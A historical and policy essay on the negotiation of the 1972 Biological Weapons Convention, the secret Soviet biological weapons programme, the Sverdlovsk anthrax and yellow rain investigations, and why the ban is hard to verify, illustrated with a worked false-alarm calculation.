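On 16 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva that the Geneva Protocol needed strengthening. He wanted to deal with biological weapons separately because chemical weapons raised harder problems and governments agreed less about them. In a working paper of 6 August he proposed a ban on producing, possessing or using biological agents for hostile purposes. The paper reached American senators through Meselson. The U.S. Senate's *CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL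 WARFARE* (1969) includes it in the record of his testimony on 30 April 1969, the day Laird asked for the review.

The US government was cautious at first. On 3 July 1969 its ambassador in Geneva, James Leonard, said his government was "not clear in our own minds" whether a separate treaty on biological weapons was desirable. A week later Mulley presented a full draft, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints.

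In its first article, the parties promised never to wage biological warfare "in any circumstances". This went further than the Protocol, under which many governments had kept the right to retaliate in kind. The parties would also give up producing or acquiring agents that had no peaceful justification, give up research aimed at producing them, and destroy any stocks within three months.

Britain proposed two ways of handling complaints. A country that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. Any other complaint, such as one about secret production, would go to the Council, which could ask the Secretary-General to investigate. Britain also drafted a resolution for the Council to pass in advance, asking the Secretary-General to be ready to investigate alleged attacks "without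 delay". After that, no member could have blocked such an investigation, because it would not have needed another Council vote.

The draft had no routine inspections. Mulley explained that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare" (quoted in a presentation by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2023). He said that agents for hostile use were generally indistinguishable from those needed in medicine, and that a country could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a small building. An attack would be easier to investigate than a hidden laboratory because it would leave patients to examine.

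Some people thought this too pessimistic. In the spring of 1970 Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, told the enlarged Geneva committee, now called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, that a very high chance of detection would require more monitoring than governments would accept. She suggested that a 30 per cent chance, or even 10 per cent, might be enough to deter violations. Sweden had used the 10 per cent figure in its 1967 calculations for a nuclear test ban.

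Even a low chance of detection adds up over time. If a secret programme ran an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure every year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Whether that would deter a government depends on what it expects to happen if others find out. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute was also studying the problem, and its book *The Prevention of CBW* mentions two experimental projects on verification.

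### Germs and gas together

On 19 September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a single treaty banning chemical and biological weapons. They argued that the Geneva Protocol had covered the two together, and that a separate ban on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. Most of the non-aligned countries in Geneva also wanted a joint ban.

*Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of unsigned briefing notes among Joshua Lederberg's papers, shows what he could expect to hear from non-aligned delegates. They could not see why any state would want germ weapons, given the dangers, and they worried that a ban on germ weapons alone might seem to condone gas, which was the more important weapon. The suggested reply was that the two weapons had different military roles, so no army would build up its gas stocks to make up for losing germ weapons.

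The United States invited Lederberg to speak at an informal meeting of the committee in August 1970. In his speech, which the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1970) later circulated, he warned that once research had made biological weapons reliable, it might be too late to persuade the major powers to give them up. This was a good reason not to wait for either an agreement on gas or a workable system of inspection.

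On 25 August twelve non-aligned countries, including Sweden, India and Mexico, called on the committee to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. They also wanted verification to combine national and international measures. The UN General Assembly commended their approach later that year.

The US government was also demanding verification at the time, but only for chemical weapons. Guhin (1969), in *CBW Resolutions at the UN*, attached a State Department cable calling the Soviet draft, which covered both chemical and biological weapons, "seriously defective", in particular because it had no verification provisions. The same cable supported the British draft, which covered only biological weapons and provided for investigating complaints but not for inspectors. Nixon had just decided to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent, and his government would not give them up without reliable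 assurance that other countries had done the same. It did not need that assurance for biological weapons because it was giving them up anyway.

### The Soviet reversal

As late as February 1971, Reuters reported that the Soviet Union would keep pressing for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons, according to a headline listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. On 30 March, the Soviet Union and six allies presented a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins, though they still wanted a chemical ban and called the draft a "first possible step". The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) described the change as sudden, after two years of Soviet criticism of the British proposal.

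*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* gives the best contemporary explanation. Guhin told Kissinger that the Soviet government apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted earlier that ratification would make a shift possible. Guhin was writing on the day of the announcement and could only guess. If he was right, the Soviet government miscalculated, because the United States took nearly four more years to ratify.

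Nixon's government soon agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text. It insisted on removing clauses implying that the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, but was much less concerned about losing Britain's proposed ban on use. Secretary of State Rogers advised Nixon that a ban on possession would achieve the same purpose, because a state cannot use weapons it does not have. The United States therefore asked only for a statement in the preamble.

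The American and Soviet delegates, who co-chaired the committee, submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The text, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), has no article on use and no special role for the Secretary-General. It also drops Britain's promise of help for a country under attack. Press headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that Britain refused to sponsor the draft and was trying to improve it within days.

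The other delegations did get some changes, which the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971) listed in its annual report. The words "never in any circumstances" returned at Egypt's suggestion, though they now applied to developing and possessing the weapons. Sweden obtained a broad definition of toxins. Six delegations, including Britain's, asked for an article on assistance, and The Trench (2018) traces its final version to Britain's 1968 working paper. Canada and Morocco wanted each country to report when it had destroyed its stocks, but the treaty does not require this. On 28 September Britain joined eleven other countries in sponsoring the revised text.

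| | British draft, July 1969 | US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Banned in all circumstances | Mentioned only in the preamble | Mentioned in the preamble; possession banned in all circumstances |
| **Toxins** | Not covered | Covered | Covered, whatever their origin |
| **Research** | Banned if aimed at producing weapons | Not mentioned, though development is banned | Not mentioned, though development is banned |
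| **Destruction of stocks** | Within three months | Deadline left blank | Within nine months |
| **Complaint of an attack** | Secretary-General investigates | Security Council decides whether to investigate | Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| **Help for a victim** | If the Security Council finds that there was an attack | No article | If the Security Council finds that a violation put the country in danger |

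In November 1971 the British MP Greville Janner asked whether the government would try to restore the ban on use and the automatic investigations. The minister Joseph Godber called the text "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and warned that reopening it could put the treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971). He said that Britain had put most of its effort into making the treaty cover use and had gone "a considerable way" towards succeeding, but he did not mention any similar success on investigations.

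### Why nobody held out for inspectors

Other arms control agreements of the period provided for checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, points out that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Latin America's nuclear-free zone had its own agency. The American and Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites, radar and other remote monitoring equipment, which would not reveal what a laboratory was making.

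The Soviet Union opposed inspection more generally. During the same 1971 session, its delegation said it would sign a ban on underground nuclear tests if each country relied on its own means of detection. Its draft of the biological convention also made no provision for inspectors. But neither Britain nor the United States asked for inspections in these negotiations, so the Soviet Union never had to accept or refuse them.

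American officials had their own reasons for not asking for inspections. Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971 that on-site verification would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR" to work. The US agencies all considered the complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

The agencies' conclusion that the treaty was adequate without inspections depended on their belief that germ weapons had little military use, so a hidden Soviet arsenal would give the Soviet Union little advantage. The United States had also already given up its own weapons, so it would lose almost nothing by joining the treaty, even if others cheated. Kissinger wrote that it was in the country's interest to bind others to a policy it had already adopted.

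This lack of American demand for inspections was probably the most important of the three reasons. The United States refused to give up chemical weapons without verification, and the chemical talks lasted two decades. If it had taken the same position on biological weapons, there would probably have been no treaty in 1972. British doubts made it easier to accept a treaty without inspectors, and Soviet opposition made inspections look unobtainable, but the United States did not want inspections enough to test whether they were.

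Nixon's renunciation may also have weakened the American bargaining position, because the United States had already promised to destroy its weapons and could no longer offer to do so in exchange for inspections. The loss was probably small, since there is little sign that anyone in Washington had wanted to make such a trade. The renunciation also made the American commitment to a treaty more believable.

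### What the parties promised

The convention has fifteen short articles. Article I contains the general purpose criterion, which bans agents by a country's purpose in holding them, not by a list. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but could not justify keeping enough to fill bombs. Article I also bans outright weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

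This wording also covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972, which a list could not have done. But finding an agent in a laboratory does not by itself prove a violation. The Netherlands and Italy had asked for the word "protective" so that countries could go on developing defences. The American and Soviet delegates said that the word did not provide a way around the ban.

The other main articles work as follows:

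- Article II gives parties nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their weapons and agents or turn them to peaceful uses.
- Article III forbids them to transfer the weapons to anyone, or to help any state or international organisation acquire them.
- Article IV requires each party to enforce the ban on its own territory and anywhere else under its control.
- Article V commits parties to consult one another about any problems, either directly or through the United Nations.
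- Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council about a violation, and obliges every party to cooperate if the Council investigates.
- Article VII promises assistance to a party that asks for it, if the Council decides that a violation has put that party in danger.
- Article X gives parties a right to take part in exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.
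- Article XIII lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Parties also promised to continue negotiating on chemical weapons and to hold a conference after five years to review the treaty. Articles III and X can conflict because much of the equipment used in peaceful biology is dual use, meaning it could also serve a weapons programme. The treaty does not set out how a government should decide whether a particular sale would help medicine or a weapons programme.

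### A complaint against a permanent member

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China in the 1970s) are permanent and can veto any decision of substance. Suppose a small country came to believe, soon after the treaty took effect, that the Soviet Union was secretly producing germ weapons.

A small country that suspected the Soviet Union of a violation would probably start with consultation under Article V. The Soviet Union would have to consult but could deny the charge, because the article does not oblige a party to open its laboratories to inspection. The small country could then complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Its complaint should include "all possible evidence", but the best evidence would be inside the Soviet Union, where only an investigation could find it.

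The Council would next have to decide whether to investigate, and the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member could deny that the rule applied. If the veto stood, the Soviet Union would not be breaking its promise to cooperate, because that promise covers only investigations the Council has started.

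A veto could also stop the Council from punishing the Soviet Union, or from finding under Article VII that a violation had put the small country in danger. Other countries could still choose to help, but the treaty would not oblige them to. A permanent member could use its veto to protect an ally, and France and China could do so without having joined the treaty. The accuser could still publish its evidence, raise the matter at a review conference, or withdraw.

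Under Britain's original procedure, the Secretary-General could have investigated a complaint about an attack without a new vote, and the Soviet Union could have used its veto only to stop the Council from acting on the report. By dropping the procedure, the negotiators gave up a useful way to investigate biological attacks. But it would not have helped to expose a secret weapons programme in peacetime, because a complaint about secret production would still have gone to the Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked it. According to The Trench, the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed a similar mechanism outside the convention in 1988, which allowed the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use.

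### Signature and ratification

Mathews, in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, recalls that several states expressed regret over the missing controls as soon as the negotiations closed in September 1971. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, France abstained because it thought the treaty lacked adequate international controls and might weaken the Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons. France banned biological weapons under its own law instead. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the convention a "sham" and objected that it did not cover chemical weapons.

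American officials were pleased with the treaty but did not consider it one of their most important. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers called it a noteworthy achievement but wrote that it "does not rank in importance" with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He therefore suggested holding the signing ceremony at the State Department rather than the White House. Governments signed the convention in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972. Less than two weeks earlier, Laird had publicly urged the Soviet Union to destroy its germ weapons.

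Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back until the dispute over tear gas and herbicides was settled. By the time ACDA's director, Fred Iklé, testified on 10 December 1974, 110 countries had signed and about 36 had ratified. The convention could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it too.

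Iklé told the senators in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that verification would be difficult in relatively closed societies, particularly for the ban on development. He still thought the treaty was in the country's interest. He considered verifying the ban less important because the weapons had doubtful military value. He also considered them morally repugnant and thought widespread membership could discourage other countries from competing to develop them. He warned against treating the convention's "limited verifiability" as a precedent for agreements on other weapons. Kissinger had reported much the same worry to Nixon in 1969.

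The Senate approved the convention unanimously on 16 December 1974, President Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975, and the treaty came into force on 26 March. Stocks had to be destroyed within nine months, by 26 December. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to Ford that they had been in full compliance by that date, but other governments had no right under the treaty to check.

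## How did the Soviet Union break the convention, and how was it found out?

When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, but it had been working on them since 1928 and had recently begun a large expansion. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, counts 18 years of successful cheating in slides published by CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre.

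Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the civilian half of the programme who defected or talked later. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of them for a 900-page history. The military's files remain closed, and Zilinskas warns in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that even senior civilian managers lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made decisions.

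### A civilian front

A directorate of the General Staff ran the military institutes, including one at Sverdlovsk in the Urals. The government also created Biopreparat, under a top secret order of 1971, and presented it as a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat had five main centres and about forty smaller sites, including standby factories that could make weapons in a war. The agriculture ministry had its own programme against crops and livestock.

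Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories. Local people heard that it did civilian work, which Leitenberg estimates made up about 15 per cent of the total. Employees with some clearance heard that it worked on defence against germ weapons. Only a few had clearance to know that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 people out of 4,200 had it, though Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought anyone but an infant could have guessed. Pravda reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles on the ban and on destroying stocks.

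The expansion was meant to apply genetic engineering, then new, to weapons. By Leitenberg's account, it had produced new types of weapons by about 1990, but the Soviet Union stockpiled only the older, unmodified kind.

Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. The highest comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives his total as about 70,000 people, with some 40,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 in the military institutes and 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in a network of laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories, for a total of at most 42,000.

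Much of the gap probably depends on who counts as a weapons worker. Only about 9,000 of Alibek's 40,000 Biopreparat employees were scientists and engineers. The Federation also describes Biopreparat's staff as split roughly evenly between work on weapons and work on cures, which is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's 15 per cent. Alibek's total would fall to about 50,000 if it excluded half of Biopreparat's staff. Even the lowest figure is several times the staff of the American programme at its wartime peak.

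### Why Moscow expanded

In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was doing badly. Domaradsky said that the military command had considered ending it, and that many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Pentagon analysts took a similar view of the US programme. Soviet biology was also far behind. Until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose followers suppressed genetics.

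Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, wanted the money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee, arguing that the new biology was vital for weapons and that the country needed a programme on the scale of its nuclear one. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, that nobody would fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His ally in the General Staff was Yefim Smirnov, a general and physician who had promoted germ weapons for decades.

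While Meselson and PSAC were arguing against germ weapons in Washington, some of the leading biologists in Moscow were arguing for them. Money explains part of the difference. Meselson's Harvard laboratory was well funded whatever happened to Fort Detrick, while Ovchinnikov could use a weapons programme to get laboratories for his whole field.

The evidence for Ovchinnikov's role is good but indirect. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the memorandum, had never read it and knew its contents from friends. Scientists may also overrate their profession's influence. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the real decision, with Smirnov as its main advocate, whereas Leitenberg describes the Defence Ministry as unenthusiastic and suspects that the commission in charge of weapons procurement played a part. The Soviet leaders may simply have seen a chance to gain an advantage once the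 Americans had stopped. Neither historian could establish what the weapons were for, though many of the former scientists they interviewed guessed that the target was China.

Soviet disbelief in Nixon's renunciation also played some part. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers regularly told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued, but presented no evidence. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. The claim was still useful to them because it gave the staff a patriotic reason to break a treaty.

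American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965 it fed Moscow false information about American germ weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. After November 1969, American intelligence led Moscow to believe that the United States had kept a hidden offensive programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". The operation ended in mid-1971, after someone at an FBI briefing alerted the National Security Council.

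Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", and it is hard to disagree, since the United States was undermining its own renunciation while negotiating a treaty based on it. However, Leitenberg notes in the CISSM slides that the false reports do not appear in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the scientists' memorandum, and that none of his informants had heard of them. The deception may have strengthened an existing belief, but there is no evidence that it caused the expansion.

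### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and in early 1980 it reported an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes CIA and Pentagon reports from autumn 1979 that treated a weapons accident as only one possibility.

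By March 1980 American analysts were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was probably anthrax of the lungs, that it came from an accident at the military institute, and that the quantity released was too large for any peaceful purpose. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence to conclude that the site was still producing them. Either stockpiling or production would have broken the convention.

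The Soviet government replied that anthrax had broken out among livestock, as it often did in the region, and that people had caught it by eating meat sold illegally. American analysts rejected this and blamed a cloud of germs. But cases had continued for about six weeks, and textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of roughly a week at most, so a single cloud should have made everyone ill within days. The analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals that the cloud had infected.

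The CIA asked Meselson for advice. He doubted the American theory because he saw no evidence of the intestinal cases it required, and most of the reports were second-hand. Later he learned that Donald Ellis, an American physicist who lived in Sverdlovsk during part of the outbreak, had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson told Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he found the meat story at least plausible, since bad meat can sit in a refrigerator for weeks, and that he decided the only way to find out was to go to Sverdlovsk.

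The Soviet authorities would not let Meselson visit Sverdlovsk, but in August 1986 they allowed him to come to Moscow, where he met four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, all the deaths from intestinal anthrax, and traced the outbreak to one contaminated batch of bone meal sold as animal feed. Meselson did not accept everything they told him, and wrote "(how?)" next to their estimate of how many people had eaten infected meat.

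He was less guarded in print. After Soviet doctors lectured in the United States in April 1988, Meselson (1988) called their account plausible in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* and said the American version needed an objective review. He now says that he was only reporting what the Russians had told him and should have made that clearer. But the article also suggested that more Soviet documents might end "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

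The article also mentions only the dead lymph nodes around the intestines, although he recorded in his 1986 notes that autopsy photographs showed them around the lungs too. This would not have settled the question, because an infection spreads through the body in its late stages, but damage in that part of the chest was some of the evidence that later changed his mind.

### The map and the wind

Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, with a team that included Jeanne Guillemin and one of the doctors he had met in Moscow. Some of them returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to rebuild the list of victims from gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead drawn up to compensate the families. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors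 or their families. The resulting table in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The team then had to work out where the victims had been infected. Five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes at a base next to the military institute. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they had probably been exposed in the daytime that week. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients and mapped where each had probably spent those days. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran from the institute to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

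Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the city's airport showed that 2 April was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind had blown along this line. Fewer than 2 per cent of the readings from the rest of the month matched that direction.

The outbreak lasted for weeks because anthrax spores can stay in the lungs that long before causing disease, as experiments on monkeys had shown decades earlier. If everyone was infected on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. American analysts and Meselson had both relied on the shorter incubation period given in textbooks, so the analysts attributed the later cases to contaminated meat, and Meselson doubted that a cloud of spores had caused the outbreak.

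The team could not explain why none of the recorded patients was under 24. More importantly, mapping the victims could show where the anthrax came from but not what the institute was doing with it. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release at anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. An amount that small might have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of Fort Detrick, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate.

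Former insiders are more persuasive than the calculation on what the site was for. Alibek described it as an industrial production plant, and Zilinskas also says it was for mass production. Alibek told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He may be right, but Meselson says he does not know.

The Russian military never accepted the findings. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, General Valentin Yevstigneyev objected that nobody at the base had fallen ill and that an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days. But the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived in the institute's compound, and the monkey experiments contradict his second claim.

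American intelligence was therefore right by early 1980 about the source and main route of infection, though wrong about some details. A CIA memorandum treated the almost exclusive use of troops to handle the outbreak as evidence of a weapons accident, but the field study found that the military had taken little or no part in the medical response.

### Yellow rain

The same intelligence agencies did much worse with another accusation. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. An American university laboratory reported finding mycotoxins on a leaf from Cambodia, and later in samples from people who said they had been attacked.

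Meselson and several colleagues examined the yellow spots and found that they were largely pollen. The grains had lost the protein inside them, as pollen does when bees digest it. Thomas Seeley, a specialist in bee behaviour, recognised the spots as bee droppings. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave the nest in large groups to defecate, often too high for people below to notice. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand to look for a shower of droppings, and one fell on them. Meanwhile, American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm that they contained the toxins.

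American officials replied that bee droppings do not kill people and could not explain the toxins in victims' blood. Some suggested the attackers had mixed pollen into the poison. Others thought witnesses might have confused droppings with the residue of real attacks. The government never withdrew the charge. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer re-examined a large body of declassified evidence and found that it strongly supported the conclusion that some chemical or biological weapon had been used, although they did not consider the case proved.

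The bee explanation accounts very well for the yellow spots. It does not rule out chemical attacks on the Hmong, who were certainly under military attack. But the charge that the Soviet Union supplied mycotoxins now looks weak. CISSM's slides state without qualification that the Soviet programme produced no mycotoxins, and Leitenberg is not an apologist for that programme.

Meselson was therefore probably right about yellow rain and wrong about Sverdlovsk in the same decade, although in both cases he distrusted second-hand testimony and looked for a natural cause. Wampler and Blanton suggest that yellow rain made him more suspicious of what the same agencies told him about Sverdlovsk. Access also mattered, because he could collect his own samples in Thailand, while in Moscow he saw the photographs and figures that Soviet officials chose to show him. When he could finally go door to door in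 Sverdlovsk, he and his colleagues overturned his earlier view and published the evidence against it.

### Two defectors and an admission

Neither dispute revealed how large the Soviet programme was. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on it was meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Outside scientists were no better informed, and in 1989 Meselson told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had a stockpile of biological weapons.

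That October Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas puts the defection in March.) He was the first insider to describe the programme, and his debriefing took several months. On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately to Moscow because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Since 1986, the Politburo had been discussing the risk that a chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It had ordered the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons to be destroyed, but research continued. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep the programme hidden. In 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page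 description of the programme. Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he would find out about it, and then that there were no such weapons.

Other officials either lied knowingly or had been kept in the dark. Alibek recalled bringing the written denial to a deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". Meselson says a Soviet diplomat in Geneva once asked him for the coordinates of the Sverdlovsk institute, because the foreign ministry had to declare the site to other countries and the defence ministry would not say where it was.

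Russia admitted the violation only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. On 11 April Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, and in an interview that May he said that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. Leitenberg thinks American pressure forced him to go public. In September Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation in a joint statement with the United States and Britain, which also promised visits to military sites. That same month, however, the head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee disarmament said he doubted that the anthrax had come from the military institute. The field study therefore still mattered, because its evidence did not depend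 on official statements.

Alibek defected that autumn, after Yeltsin's admission. He had been the second-ranking official at Biopreparat and had run one of its largest factories. He gave outsiders a much fuller picture of the programme, but was less reliable on matters outside his own work. Leitenberg rejects his claim that the Soviet Union had developed a long-range missile to carry germs, noting that Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings. Leitenberg also dismisses the allegation that the Red Army used tularemia at Stalingrad in 1942, which Alibek helped to spread.

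Yeltsin promised to dismiss the generals who had run the programme but never did. Russia later took the official position that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive biological weapons programme.

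## Why is a ban on biological weapons hard to verify?

The Soviet Union broke the convention from the time it took effect in 1975, and other governments had no clear idea of the scale until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Inspectors in Iraq and Russia in the 1990s found that most signs of a germ weapons programme also appear in ordinary biological work.

*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) defines verification as a systematic way of "providing an increased level of assurance" that parties are complying, and of investigating possible non-compliance. By this definition, verification can be useful even if it is not conclusive.

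### What inspectors would look for

A nuclear inspector can compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves, and treat a shortfall as a warning. Revill and colleagues quote Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological arms control, who writes that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification". Microbes multiply, so the amount in a freezer on the day of a visit is a poor guide to what a country could have later. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that carried out the last inspections in Iraq, notes that a single vial of seed stock is enough to start large-scale production, so a government could destroy its whole stockpile in front of inspectors and still replace it.

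Inspectors also learn little from the equipment. UNMOVIC considered all biological production equipment dual use, with no feature that points unambiguously to weapons work. Operators can clean a site before inspectors arrive, so a negative sample may prove little. Positive samples can mislead too, because laboratories make mistakes and anthrax occurs naturally in the soil of many farming regions.

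Even if inspectors found an agent and knew how much there was, they would still have to decide what it was for. Because the convention permits protective work, the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

### American defence work in 2001

The United States provided an awkward example in September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed secret American research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The projects included a model of a biological bomb and a plant able to produce agents, according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001). The government was also planning to produce a new strain of anthrax.

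Officials said they were trying to understand the threat. A Pentagon spokeswoman said at a briefing that the United States had complied with the convention in all instances (International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001). The White House called the work purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001).

The bomb was the hardest part to defend. Article I's exception for protective purposes does not extend to weapons or delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use. A lawyer could argue that a model built for testing is not designed for hostile use. That may well be right, but it depends on what the builders intended, which inspectors cannot determine from a sample. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States had also left the work out of its yearly declarations to the other parties.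 Inspectors who found the same plant and bomb in Iraq would almost certainly have reported a weapons programme.

Nixon's secret order of 1969 left the limit on offensive research vague, and it was still unclear 32 years later. Scale helps somewhat in telling offensive work from defensive work, since nobody needs tons of agent to test a vaccine. But an offensive programme looks most like a defensive one in its early stages, when finding it would be most useful.

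### A hundred false alarms

Illicit sites are rare, so even a good inspection would mostly raise alarms about innocent ones. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that 2,000 laboratories and factories could support a weapons programme and that 4 of them do. An inspection catches 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. If inspectors visit every site once, they can expect:

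- true alarms: 0.80 × 4 = 3.2
- false alarms: 0.05 × 1,996 = 99.8

Only about 3 per cent of the alarms point to real violations, and one of the four violators has probably passed inspection. Any government that inspectors accused could fairly reply that nearly all such accusations are wrong.

The same result can be put as odds. Before the visit, the odds that a given site is illicit are 1 to 499. An illicit site is 16 times as likely as an innocent one to raise an alarm (80 divided by 5), so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 31. Further independent evidence of a violation would raise them again.

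| Approach | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit to all 2,000 sites | 3.2 | 99.8 | 3% |
| A second visit to every flagged site | 2.6 | 5.0 | 34% |
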